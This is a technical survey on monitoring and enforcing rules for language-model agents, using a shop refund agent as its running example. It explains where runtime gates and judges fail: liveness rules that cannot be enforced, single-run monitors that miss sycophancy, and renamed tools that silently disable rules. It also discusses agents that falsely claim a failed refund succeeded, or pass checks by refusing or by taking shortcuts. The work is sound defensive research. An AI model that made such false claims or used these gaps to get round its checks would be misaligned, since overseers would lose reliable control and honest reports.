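Some rules also need running totals. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example of an assistant that must not send any one recipient more than a fixed sum per day. A monitor for this needs a separate counter for each recipient and day, which is easy to program. But if a language has two counters that can go down as well as up, and its rules can test whether they are zero, no program can always determine whether a given set of rules could ever block anything. Ray proves that a program can always answer this question, though possibly slowly, for a language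 whose counters only go up and whose rules compare them only with constants. That language can still express daily caps, so a developer loses little by staying within it.

### Failure rates

"The agent verifies the customer before a refund in at least 95 percent of runs" is a statement about an agent, and no single trace can break it. *Probabilistic temporal logic* expresses it by putting a threshold on an ordinary formula:

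P≥0.95 [not ((not verify) U refund)].

*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) presents PriTL, a learner for such rules. PriTL learns from Markov chains labelled good or bad, each describing the behaviour of a whole system. It enumerates ordinary formulas and calculates the probability that each chain satisfies them. It looks for a formula whose lowest probability among the good chains exceeds its highest among the bad ones by more than a set margin (0.05 in the experiments), and puts the threshold halfway between those two probabilities.

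Suppose the shop has four versions of its agent. The two good ones obey the verification rule with probabilities 0.98 and 0.95, and the two bad ones with probabilities 0.80 and 0.71. PriTL would set the threshold at 0.875, the midpoint of the gap between 0.80 and 0.95. If no single formula leaves a large enough gap, PriTL tries combinations of formulas.

PriTL was quick on small problems. Roy, Pote and colleagues used a slippery version of FrozenLake to compare ten strategies trained to reach a campsite while avoiding holes with ten trained only to reach the campsite. PriTL took 1.8 seconds to return the rule that the probability of never falling into a hole must exceed 0.76. The slowest of the five tasks took 24 seconds. All five used three propositions and chains with at most a few thousand states in total.

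Agent traces would first have to be converted into Markov chains. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues learned suitable chains from their security-testing agent, but no published study seems to have applied PriTL to such chains. One obstacle is that PriTL treats the probabilities in a chain as exact. If an agent obeyed a rule in 19 of 20 recorded runs, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75 to almost 100 percent, a range wider than the gap in the shop example. If the developer already has a candidate rule, it is simpler and safer to count how many runs of each version obey it.

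### Comparing one run with another

Suppose a customer asks which of two tents is better value and mentions liking the blue one, and the agent recommends the blue tent. Another customer asks the same question but mentions liking the green one, and the agent recommends the green tent. Either answer could be honest advice, so the fault, usually called sycophancy, is visible only when someone compares the two runs.

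A requirement on a set of runs, rather than on each run separately, is a *hyperproperty*. HyperLTL, a logic that *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) sets out in detail, expresses hyperproperties by giving each run a name. With π and π′ as names for any two runs, the rule for the shop is

for all π, for all π′: G (same question in π and π′) → G (same recommendation in π and π′).

*The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) notes that ordinary linear temporal logic is the special case with only one such "for all" or "for some". The step to two runs matters a great deal for monitoring. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) considers a similar rule, about which private facts may influence what an agent discloses. It proves that a monitor that reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of that rule.

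A judge can't make up for a missing second run by imagining one. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) gave language models single transcripts that might contain another customer's data, built so that nothing in the text showed whether they did. Judges that imagined a second run and compared it with the first did no better than chance. They did much better when they received a real second run and instructions for comparing the two.

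*Mining Hyperproperties using Temporal Logics* (Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to mine rules that compare runs with each other from recorded runs, motivated by security policies and robustness. No published work seems to apply it to language-model agents. A developer can also join the two runs of each pair into one trace, with event names such as "recommend_blue_1" and "recommend_blue_2", and give the labelled traces to an ordinary LTLf learner. This works best when the runs have the same number of turns, since otherwise someone has to decide which steps correspond.

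The harder problem is getting suitable pairs. A thousand ordinary runs contain 499,500 pairs, but hardly any consist of the same question with different opinions attached, so the developer has to create them, for example by running each of 200 questions twice, with opposite opinions. A model's answers also vary at random, so a difference within one pair proves little. Xu shows that the number of reruns needed grows with the inverse square of the effect to be detected, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many reruns.

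### What the labeller has to supply

Suppose a refund fails and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. The order of events is easy to express:

F (refund_failed and X ((not refund_paid) U claims_paid)).

The only difficulty is in "claims_paid", because a person or program has to read the message and decide what it asserts. A more expressive rule language would not help with this, since any mistake by the labeller would remain in the more complicated formula.

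Calling the message deceptive adds a claim about what the agent intended. The trace shows that the failure notice was in the agent's context when it wrote the message, so the agent could have known the message was false. The trace doesn't show whether the agent misread the notice or meant to mislead. With good labels, a developer can use existing LTLf learners to mine rules for "false claim despite contrary evidence", but should not label that behavior "deception".

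### Causes

A formula can state that the agent skips verification after a customer mentions being in a hurry, but not that the hurry was the reason. Hurried customers may also write shorter messages that leave out the order number, and the agent may skip the check whenever that number is missing. Both explanations can produce exactly the same traces, so no learner in any of these languages could distinguish them. Telling them apart requires rerunning the conversations with only the mention of hurry removed, using the kind of controlled restart that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe.

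Whether blocking an action would prevent harm is also a causal question. Ray constructs two systems with identical logs and equally accurate judges. When a gate blocks an unsafe action, one system stops and the other proposes a new unsafe action. The logs were recorded with the gate off, so they don't show this difference. To find out whether a rule prevents harm, the developer has to run the agent with the rule switched on.

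### Rules that a program can check but not enforce

A correct rule in plain LTLf may still be useless for stopping a failure in progress. The verification rule is a *safety* rule, which means that every violation happens at a definite step and nothing afterwards can repair it. A program can therefore refuse the refund at that step. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation to the customer" is a *liveness* rule, which requires something to happen eventually. A confirmation might still come at any point after the payment, so the rule isn't broken until the run ends, when it is too late to stop the payment.

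Ray gives the exact boundary for a *gate*, a program that sees each proposed action and must allow or block it before it takes effect. The gate should never let a run break the rule or interfere with a run that obeys it. It can meet both conditions only if the rule is a safety rule and the gate can recognise which partial runs are still acceptable. It cannot meet both for the payment rule, because the agent may never send the confirmation if the gate allows the payment, but blocking the payment may interfere with a run that would have gone on to confirm.

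Of the six templates applied to the shop earlier, only absence and precedence give safety rules. A later event can still satisfy existence, response, succession and coexistence rules. Ranking mined rules by how well they separate failures from passes doesn't account for this difference, so a developer looking for a rule to enforce should first filter the list for safety rules.

The developer can often replace a liveness rule with a safety rule that has nearly the same purpose. The shop could require the confirmation before the payment. It could also have the payment service hold the money until the agent sends the confirmation, which works because a held payment is still reversible. Or it could forbid the agent to close the case until it has sent the confirmation, though this rule can't make the agent send it.

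Agent-C handles "after" rules in much the same way. It allows a call as long as some continuation of the run could still satisfy the rules, then checks again when the agent tries to finish. If a required call is missing, the run ends with an error. The proof that completed runs obey the rules covers only runs that end without an error, so if an agent opens a file and never closes it, Agent-C reports this but the file stays open.

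Ray's boundary also assumes that the gate always gets correct answers to yes-or-no questions about an action. That is reasonable for "has the customer passed the identity check?" but not for "does this email contain personal data?", which needs a judge. With a judge, the developer has to trade missed violations against wrongly blocked actions, and misses add up over a run, as labelling errors do.

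Limiting missed violations can mean blocking many legitimate requests. Ray tested 23 judges on 97 legitimate requests and 35 malicious ones, setting each judge's threshold with a method that limits the expected share of malicious requests missed. With a limit of 10 percent, Gemma 2 9B, an older open model, blocked 78 percent of the legitimate requests. With a limit of 5 percent, every judge had to block everything. That second result reflects the small sample more than the judges, because each half of the data contained only 17 or 18 malicious requests and the method needs at least 19 to guarantee a 5 percent limit. The judges also saw only the instructions, without the conversation around them, so they might do better in a real agent. But a developer who wants a strict guarantee for a rule about meaning will need many labelled violations and can expect to block many legitimate requests.

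### Matching failures to languages

The table gives the least expressive language that can describe each failure, along with a method for learning the rule.

| Failure | Weakest adequate language | Available miner |
|---|---|---|
| Refund before verification | LTLf | Template miners, SAT-based learners and Bolt |
| More than *k* retries | LTLf, with a formula of size 4*k* + 3 | Bolt for very small *k*; a simple count otherwise |
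| Card left frozen after an odd number of switches | State machine | RPNI, if it receives failing runs |
| Refund to the wrong card | Data-aware temporal logic, or LTLf if a program compares the cards first | Kouteili and colleagues, tested only on simple games |
| Verification in too few runs | Probabilistic temporal logic | PriTL, from Markov chains; not tried on language-model agents |
| Recommendation that follows the customer's opinion | HyperLTL | Bartocci and colleagues; not tried on language-model agents |
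| False claim that a refund succeeded | LTLf, once a labeller has marked the claim | Any LTLf learner, limited by the quality of the labels |
| Check skipped because the customer was in a hurry | None, since the cause is not in the traces | None; needs controlled reruns |

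## Choosing a small set of rules and testing it on new cases

Mining failures often produces too many rules. For example, *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and agent software into 536 descriptions, one for every 2.3 failures. Even if all 536 are accurate, a developer still has to pick a few that together account for most of the failures and test whether they hold on new cases.

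### Covering the most failures with a few rules

Taking the rules with the highest coverage works badly, because the top rules often cover the same failures. What matters is how many failures the whole set covers. Finding the best set of a given size is the *maximum coverage* problem, and the usual method is greedy:

1. Discard every rule that flags more than a chosen share of the passing cases.
2. Keep the rule that covers the most failures.
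3. From the remaining rules, keep the one that covers the most failures not yet covered.
4. Repeat step 3 until the set is full or the next rule adds too little to be worth reading.

Suppose the shop has 100 failing runs and 200 passing runs. The developer wants three rules and allows each at most four false alarms (2 percent of the passing runs).

| A run fails if the agent | Failures covered | False alarms | New failures in round 2 | New failures in round 3 |
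|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes more than 12 steps | 60 | 50 | discarded | discarded |
| Pays a refund before verification | 45 | 2 | chosen in round 1 | |
| Pays a refund without looking up the order | 40 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Pays the same refund twice | 20 | 1 | 20 (chosen) | |
| Claims that a failed refund succeeded | 15 | 4 | 15 | 12 (chosen) |

The lookup rule covers 40 failures, the second most of the four remaining rules, but the verification rule already covers 30 of them. The chosen rules cover 45 + 20 + 12 = 77 failures and raise at most seven false alarms, or 3.5 percent.

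The greedy method doesn't always find the best set, but with *k* rules its coverage is guaranteed to be at least 1 − ((*k* − 1)/*k*)^*k* of the best possible (*ExplainReduce*, 2025). That is 70 percent for three rules and never less than 63 percent. The guarantee assumes that the developer checks each rule's false alarms separately, as in step 1, instead of setting one limit for the whole set. With 30 candidates, a program can find the best set of three by trying all 4,060.

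*Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) describes a greedy algorithm that also limits the length of each rule and the overlap between rules. Low overlap helps the reader because most failures then have a single explanation. A small set may be enough. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that a few explanations accounted for most of the images on which image-recognition models showed a given behaviour, while many others applied to only a few images each.

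Coverage counts every failure equally. A rule about leaked card numbers might cover one failure in 100 and never be chosen, so the developer should add rules for rare but serious failures by hand before the search starts. For red-teaming data, the search should use the weights by seed instead of raw counts.

### Failures that no rule covers

In the example, 23 failures remain. Ten of them fit the lookup rule, so adding it as a fourth rule would raise coverage to 87 percent. Somebody has to read the other 13. Some may be passing runs mislabeled as failures, and others may involve a fault that doesn't appear in the recorded events.

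Widening an existing rule to include failures that no rule covers usually adds false alarms. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) uses one prompt to have a language model identify an error pattern the current rules miss, and a separate prompt to add exceptions to a rule that covers too much. Failures that resemble nothing else can stay on a list of individual cases to rerun after each change.

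Testing may also have missed some failure modes. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next run will show a new one by dividing the number of modes seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 30 modes have each appeared once in 2,000 ordinary runs, that chance is about 1.5 percent. But a developer who checks the estimate after every run and stops once it looks low enough will tend to stop when it is too low by chance.

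*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that a run reveals a new failure mode, and the bound stays valid however often the developer checks it. The method uses an imaginary gambler who bets that this chance is below some value *u*. Each run with nothing new increases the gambler's money slightly, and each new mode costs the gambler much more. If the true chance were *u* or higher, the probability of the money ever growing twentyfold would be at most 5 percent. When it does grow that much, the developer can rule out *u* and every higher value.

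The guarantee requires a lot of testing. On a collection of real coding sessions sorted into 538 failure modes, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new mode was below 10 percent. Using a cheap judge for most sessions cut the number of trusted labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. Broader failure modes would need fewer runs, and the developer can define "new" as any failure that existing fixes wouldn't address. The bound applies to ordinary use, not red-teaming, and doesn't account for how severe a failure is.

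### What a held-out test can show

A rule that raises no false alarms on 60 held-out passing cases may still have a false-alarm rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 60 clean results is (1 − *p*)^60. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

The test therefore shows only that the rate is probably below about 5 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this bound. If the 60 runs come from only 12 tasks, they may count as only 12 independent cases, which would raise the bound to 22 percent. Testing ten rules on the same 60 cases requires a stricter limit for each rule, which raises the 5 percent bound to about 8.5 percent.

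Even a 5 percent false-alarm rate can be too high when failures are rare. Suppose a rule catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 5 percent of passing runs, and 1 percent of all runs fail. In 10,000 runs:

- 100 runs fail, and the rule flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 runs pass, and the rule flags 495 of them.
- The rule is right about 90 / (90 + 495) = 15.4 percent of the runs it flags.

On a test set with equal numbers of failures and passes, about 95 percent of the runs the same rule flagged would be failures. That figure is misleading for everyday use. The rule may be good enough for an auditor, who would read 585 runs to find 90 failures, but not for a shop that would block 495 legitimate refunds. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9 percent. Confirming this rate takes about 330 independent passing cases with no false alarms.

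Coverage is also uncertain. If the rule catches 54 of 60 held-out failures, its true coverage is probably between 80 and 95 percent. If the developer changes the rule after seeing these results, they need to test the revised rule on fresh cases.

### Writing new cases from the rule alone

Held-out cases usually come from the same collection as the cases used for mining, so they share its quirks. A stronger test is to have a language model write new situations in which the rule predicts failure. That model should see only the rule, because if it sees the original failures, it may copy whatever really caused them into the new situations.

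To test the rule "the agent skips verification when the customer is in a hurry", the model could write 20 conversations with hurried customers, plus a copy of each with only the hurry removed. If the agent skips verification in 12 of the hurried conversations and 2 of the copies, the result supports the rule. Without the copies, 12 failures in 20 might mean only that the agent often skips verification anyway.

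ProbeAgent, the system from Huang and colleagues, automates a similar test. A language model reads a failed run and proposes a cause, including the condition that triggered the error. Another model builds *sibling tasks*, which keep the trigger but change details such as the subject or the file format. For example, an agent might analyse a spreadsheet and stop without saving the required report. A sibling task could require it to query a database and save the result in another format. The same agent attempts each sibling task, and a judge decides whether the same error recurred.

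Of 239 proposed explanations, 119 reached this stage:

| Result on sibling tasks | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Error recurred in at least two thirds of the siblings | 20 |
| Error recurred in fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| Error never recurred | 48 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

About half of the 94 explanations with enough siblings never predicted a second failure, although each had seemed to explain the first. Some of these may still be correct. If an error occurs in 10 percent of attempts, nine attempts (three at each of three siblings) will miss it 39 percent of the time. The test is also weaker than one based on the rule alone, because the model that builds the siblings has access to the original failure.

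Generated tasks need checking before their results can be trusted. ProbeAgent requires that a reference solution pass each task and that doing nothing fail it. These checks rejected 349 of 1,451 drafts, and a separate model that reviewed the instructions and grading code rejected another 638. The most common fault was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work, so the agent would appear to have avoided the predicted failure.

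### Whether people can apply the rules

To test readability, a developer can give a rule and a mixed set of cases to people who didn't write the rule, and see whether they judge the cases correctly. These people should work separately, without the discussion that AdaMAST's agreement gate allows. The set should include near misses, because a vague rule seems to fit everything. Huang and colleagues showed two annotators 30 failures, each with its assigned description and a similar description from another group. The annotators accepted 90 percent of the assigned descriptions, but also about one in six of the wrong ones.

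Shi, Lin and colleagues ran a larger test in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (September 2026). They wrote 18 candidate rubrics, each defining one way an agent can fail, and two separate panels of three people applied them to the same 182 failed runs. The panels agreed fairly well overall (a kappa of 0.66), but only 12 of the 18 rubrics individually reached 0.5, the researchers' threshold for trusting a rubric.

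The rejected rubrics don't look obviously worse than the ones that passed. One panel used "Calculation Mismatch" as a catch-all for questions with numerical answers and never used "Premature Termination". By contrast, the rubric for "Algorithmic Bug", which passed, requires the annotator to quote the faulty line of code or a test result that pinpoints the error. Requiring specific evidence is an easy way to improve any rule that a reader has to apply.

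A rule that people can apply may still be too hard for an AI judge. After 14 rounds of rewording the rubrics, a Gemini 3.1 Pro judge reached a kappa of 0.51 against the human labels, and only six of the 12 trustworthy rubrics individually reached 0.5. These figures are probably too high, since Shi and colleagues adjusted the wording and measured agreement on the same 182 runs. Longer instructions could also lower agreement. Kappa for the timeout rubric was 0.48 with the short original text and zero with an elaborate version about when to prefer that rubric over others.

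People can also agree on a category only because they were given it. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes a useful check, in which two annotators explained six failures in their own words before seeing the catalogue. All 12 explanations fitted an existing category, although the sample is tiny and a researcher matched the explanations to the categories. The study's judges agreed moderately well on whether an agent's memory had drifted to a wrong fact, but hardly at all on how (kappa between 0.00 and 0.09).

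### How people misread temporal formulas

Formulas have exact meanings, but people often get those meanings wrong. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers with some previous exposure to temporal logic to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

| Group | Wrong answers, formula to English | Wrong answers, English to formula |
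|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

A common mistake was to think that "A until B" can be true even if B never happens. About half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 in 2022 made this mistake when reading formulas. Someone who makes it would think that the shop's failure formula, "(not verify) U refund", flags the acceptable run P4.

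When writing formulas, people most often left out "always". Suppose a developer wants to forbid a refund immediately after a failed identity check and writes

verify_failed → not X refund.

Without a G in front, this formula applies only to the first step. Any run that begins with "lookup" satisfies it, whatever happens later, so a monitor would miss almost every violation.

These error rates are probably higher than they would be for typical formulas, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had already exposed misunderstandings. Still, a developer shouldn't ask a policy expert to approve a rule from its formula alone. It is safer to show the expert the rule in English, with one run that obeys it and one that breaks it, then ask them to classify a few more runs.

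### Comparing a monitor with a judge

A monitor applies a rule exactly, while a judge can interpret what the agent wrote. *AgentLTL*, from July 2026, directly compares the two on 1,917 runs in which agents answered questions about software projects. The monitor's rule required every file name, identifier and number in the answer to have appeared in a tool's output. The judge had to decide whether the run supported every factual claim.

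The monitor accepted 20.9 percent of the answers and the judge accepted 6.4 percent. They agreed on 77.6 percent, but mostly because both rejected most answers, so kappa was only 0.09. The monitor applied its rule exactly, but the rule was only a rough substitute for the question that mattered. For example, an agent can satisfy the rule by refusing to answer, since a refusal contains no names to check.

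The study also measures how well agents follow procedures. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

1 − (total weight of broken rules / total weight of all rules).

If three rules have weights of 3, 1 and 1, breaking only the first gives a score of 0.4. On 12 kinds of artificial workflow, high compliance and correct answers often did not go together. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94.4 percent of the time but had a compliance score of 0.735, while Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.874 but was right only 43.3 percent of the time. All seven models did worst on rules about the overall order of tool calls. Since the rules for each task come from a single model solution, some of these rule violations may have been harmless.

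Enforcing the same rules during a run had mixed effects. In one setting, the monitor blocked a forbidden call and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. Compliance rose for five of the seven models and fell slightly for the other two. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the five, improved from 0.596 to 0.867. A stricter setting ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Three models scored lower in this setting than with no enforcement, because the run ended before they could recover from their mistakes.

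Elkoussy and Perez, who developed AgentLTL, also used the score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. On 39 tasks with workflow patterns absent from its training, correct answers rose from 7.7 to 46.2 percent and compliance from 0.628 to 0.803. Gains were similar when the tools had unfamiliar names, so the model had probably learned more than a few fixed sequences. But half of the training reward was based on correct answers and similarity to a reference solution, so the gains can't be attributed to the rules alone.

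### Building the rules into the tools

Ordinary program checks around an agent can enforce many policy rules without a judge or a temporal formula. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (April 2026), Hong, She and colleagues examined 126 requirements for three agents: an airline assistant, a voice assistant for cars and an assistant for medical records. They found that such checks, called *symbolic guardrails*, could enforce 93 of the requirements (74 percent).

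Only five of the 93 needed temporal logic or tracking information through the system. Most needed a simple check inside a tool, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The shop could enforce its verification rule this way by storing each customer's verification status and having the refund tool check it. A mined formula can therefore help a developer discover a rule even if one line of code ends up enforcing it.

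The other 33 requirements mostly concerned tone, invented information, procedures to follow in conversation, or common sense. For example, the airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and a program can't easily tell what counts as asking. The 74 percent figure may not apply to other agents, especially ones with open-ended tasks. Language models also wrote the 57 medical requirements, 34 of which were enforceable.

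Hong and colleagues then measured how the guardrails affected the agents' usefulness. The table includes only violations of the enforceable requirements, and the guardrails reduced those violations to zero by design.

| Agent and model | Runs with violations, no guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
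| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The guardrails didn't reduce the completion rate in any of these tests. The gains for the car and medical assistants are statistically significant, but the airline tests had only 50 tasks, too few to exclude a modest loss. The results contrast with AgentGuard's needless refusals, probably because these guardrails blocked one call at a time and returned an error that explained the problem, so the agent could try a permitted alternative.

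### Retesting after a change

A new model, tool or prompt can make all of these measurements outdated. Huang and colleagues compared nine pairs of agents that differed only in the model's version or the software around it. Four of the nine pairs shared at least one narrowly defined failure mode, compared with 26 of 181 less closely related pairs. Related agents are more likely to fail in the same ways, but a developer can't assume that a rule written for one will apply to another.

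After a change, the developer should rerun the tasks behind the original failures, along with the new cases written from each rule. The developer should also check a fresh sample of ordinary runs for an increase in false alarms and for new failures. The old and new versions need the same tasks and the same number of attempts. ProbeAgent found 35 groups of failures for GLM-5 and six for GLM-5.2, but it had collected 72 failures from the older model and 11 from the newer, so the group counts aren't comparable. Even when the tasks match, small samples leave the failure rate uncertain. In a fairer comparison, Kimi K3 failed four of 18 attempts, which is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 9 to 45 percent.

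Changing a tool can disable a rule without warning. If the developer renames the refund tool "issue_credit" but doesn't update the labeller, the event "refund" disappears from the traces. Every run then satisfies the verification rule vacuously, and the fall in violations looks like an improvement. Counting how often each rule is activated will reveal the problem. A new model may also word its messages differently, so any labeller or judge that reads them needs another check against human labels.

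The method from Li and colleagues can adjust when customers start asking the same agent for different things, if the developer knows how the mix of tasks has changed. For example, if refunds made up 10 percent of the test runs but make up 30 percent of real requests, each new failure mode found in a refund run counts three times. If the agent itself changes, the developer has to start the count again.

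Better results after a model upgrade aren't enough reason to remove a safeguard. In the airline tests from Hong and colleagues, GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o, but in one run in five it still broke a rule that a program could have enforced.
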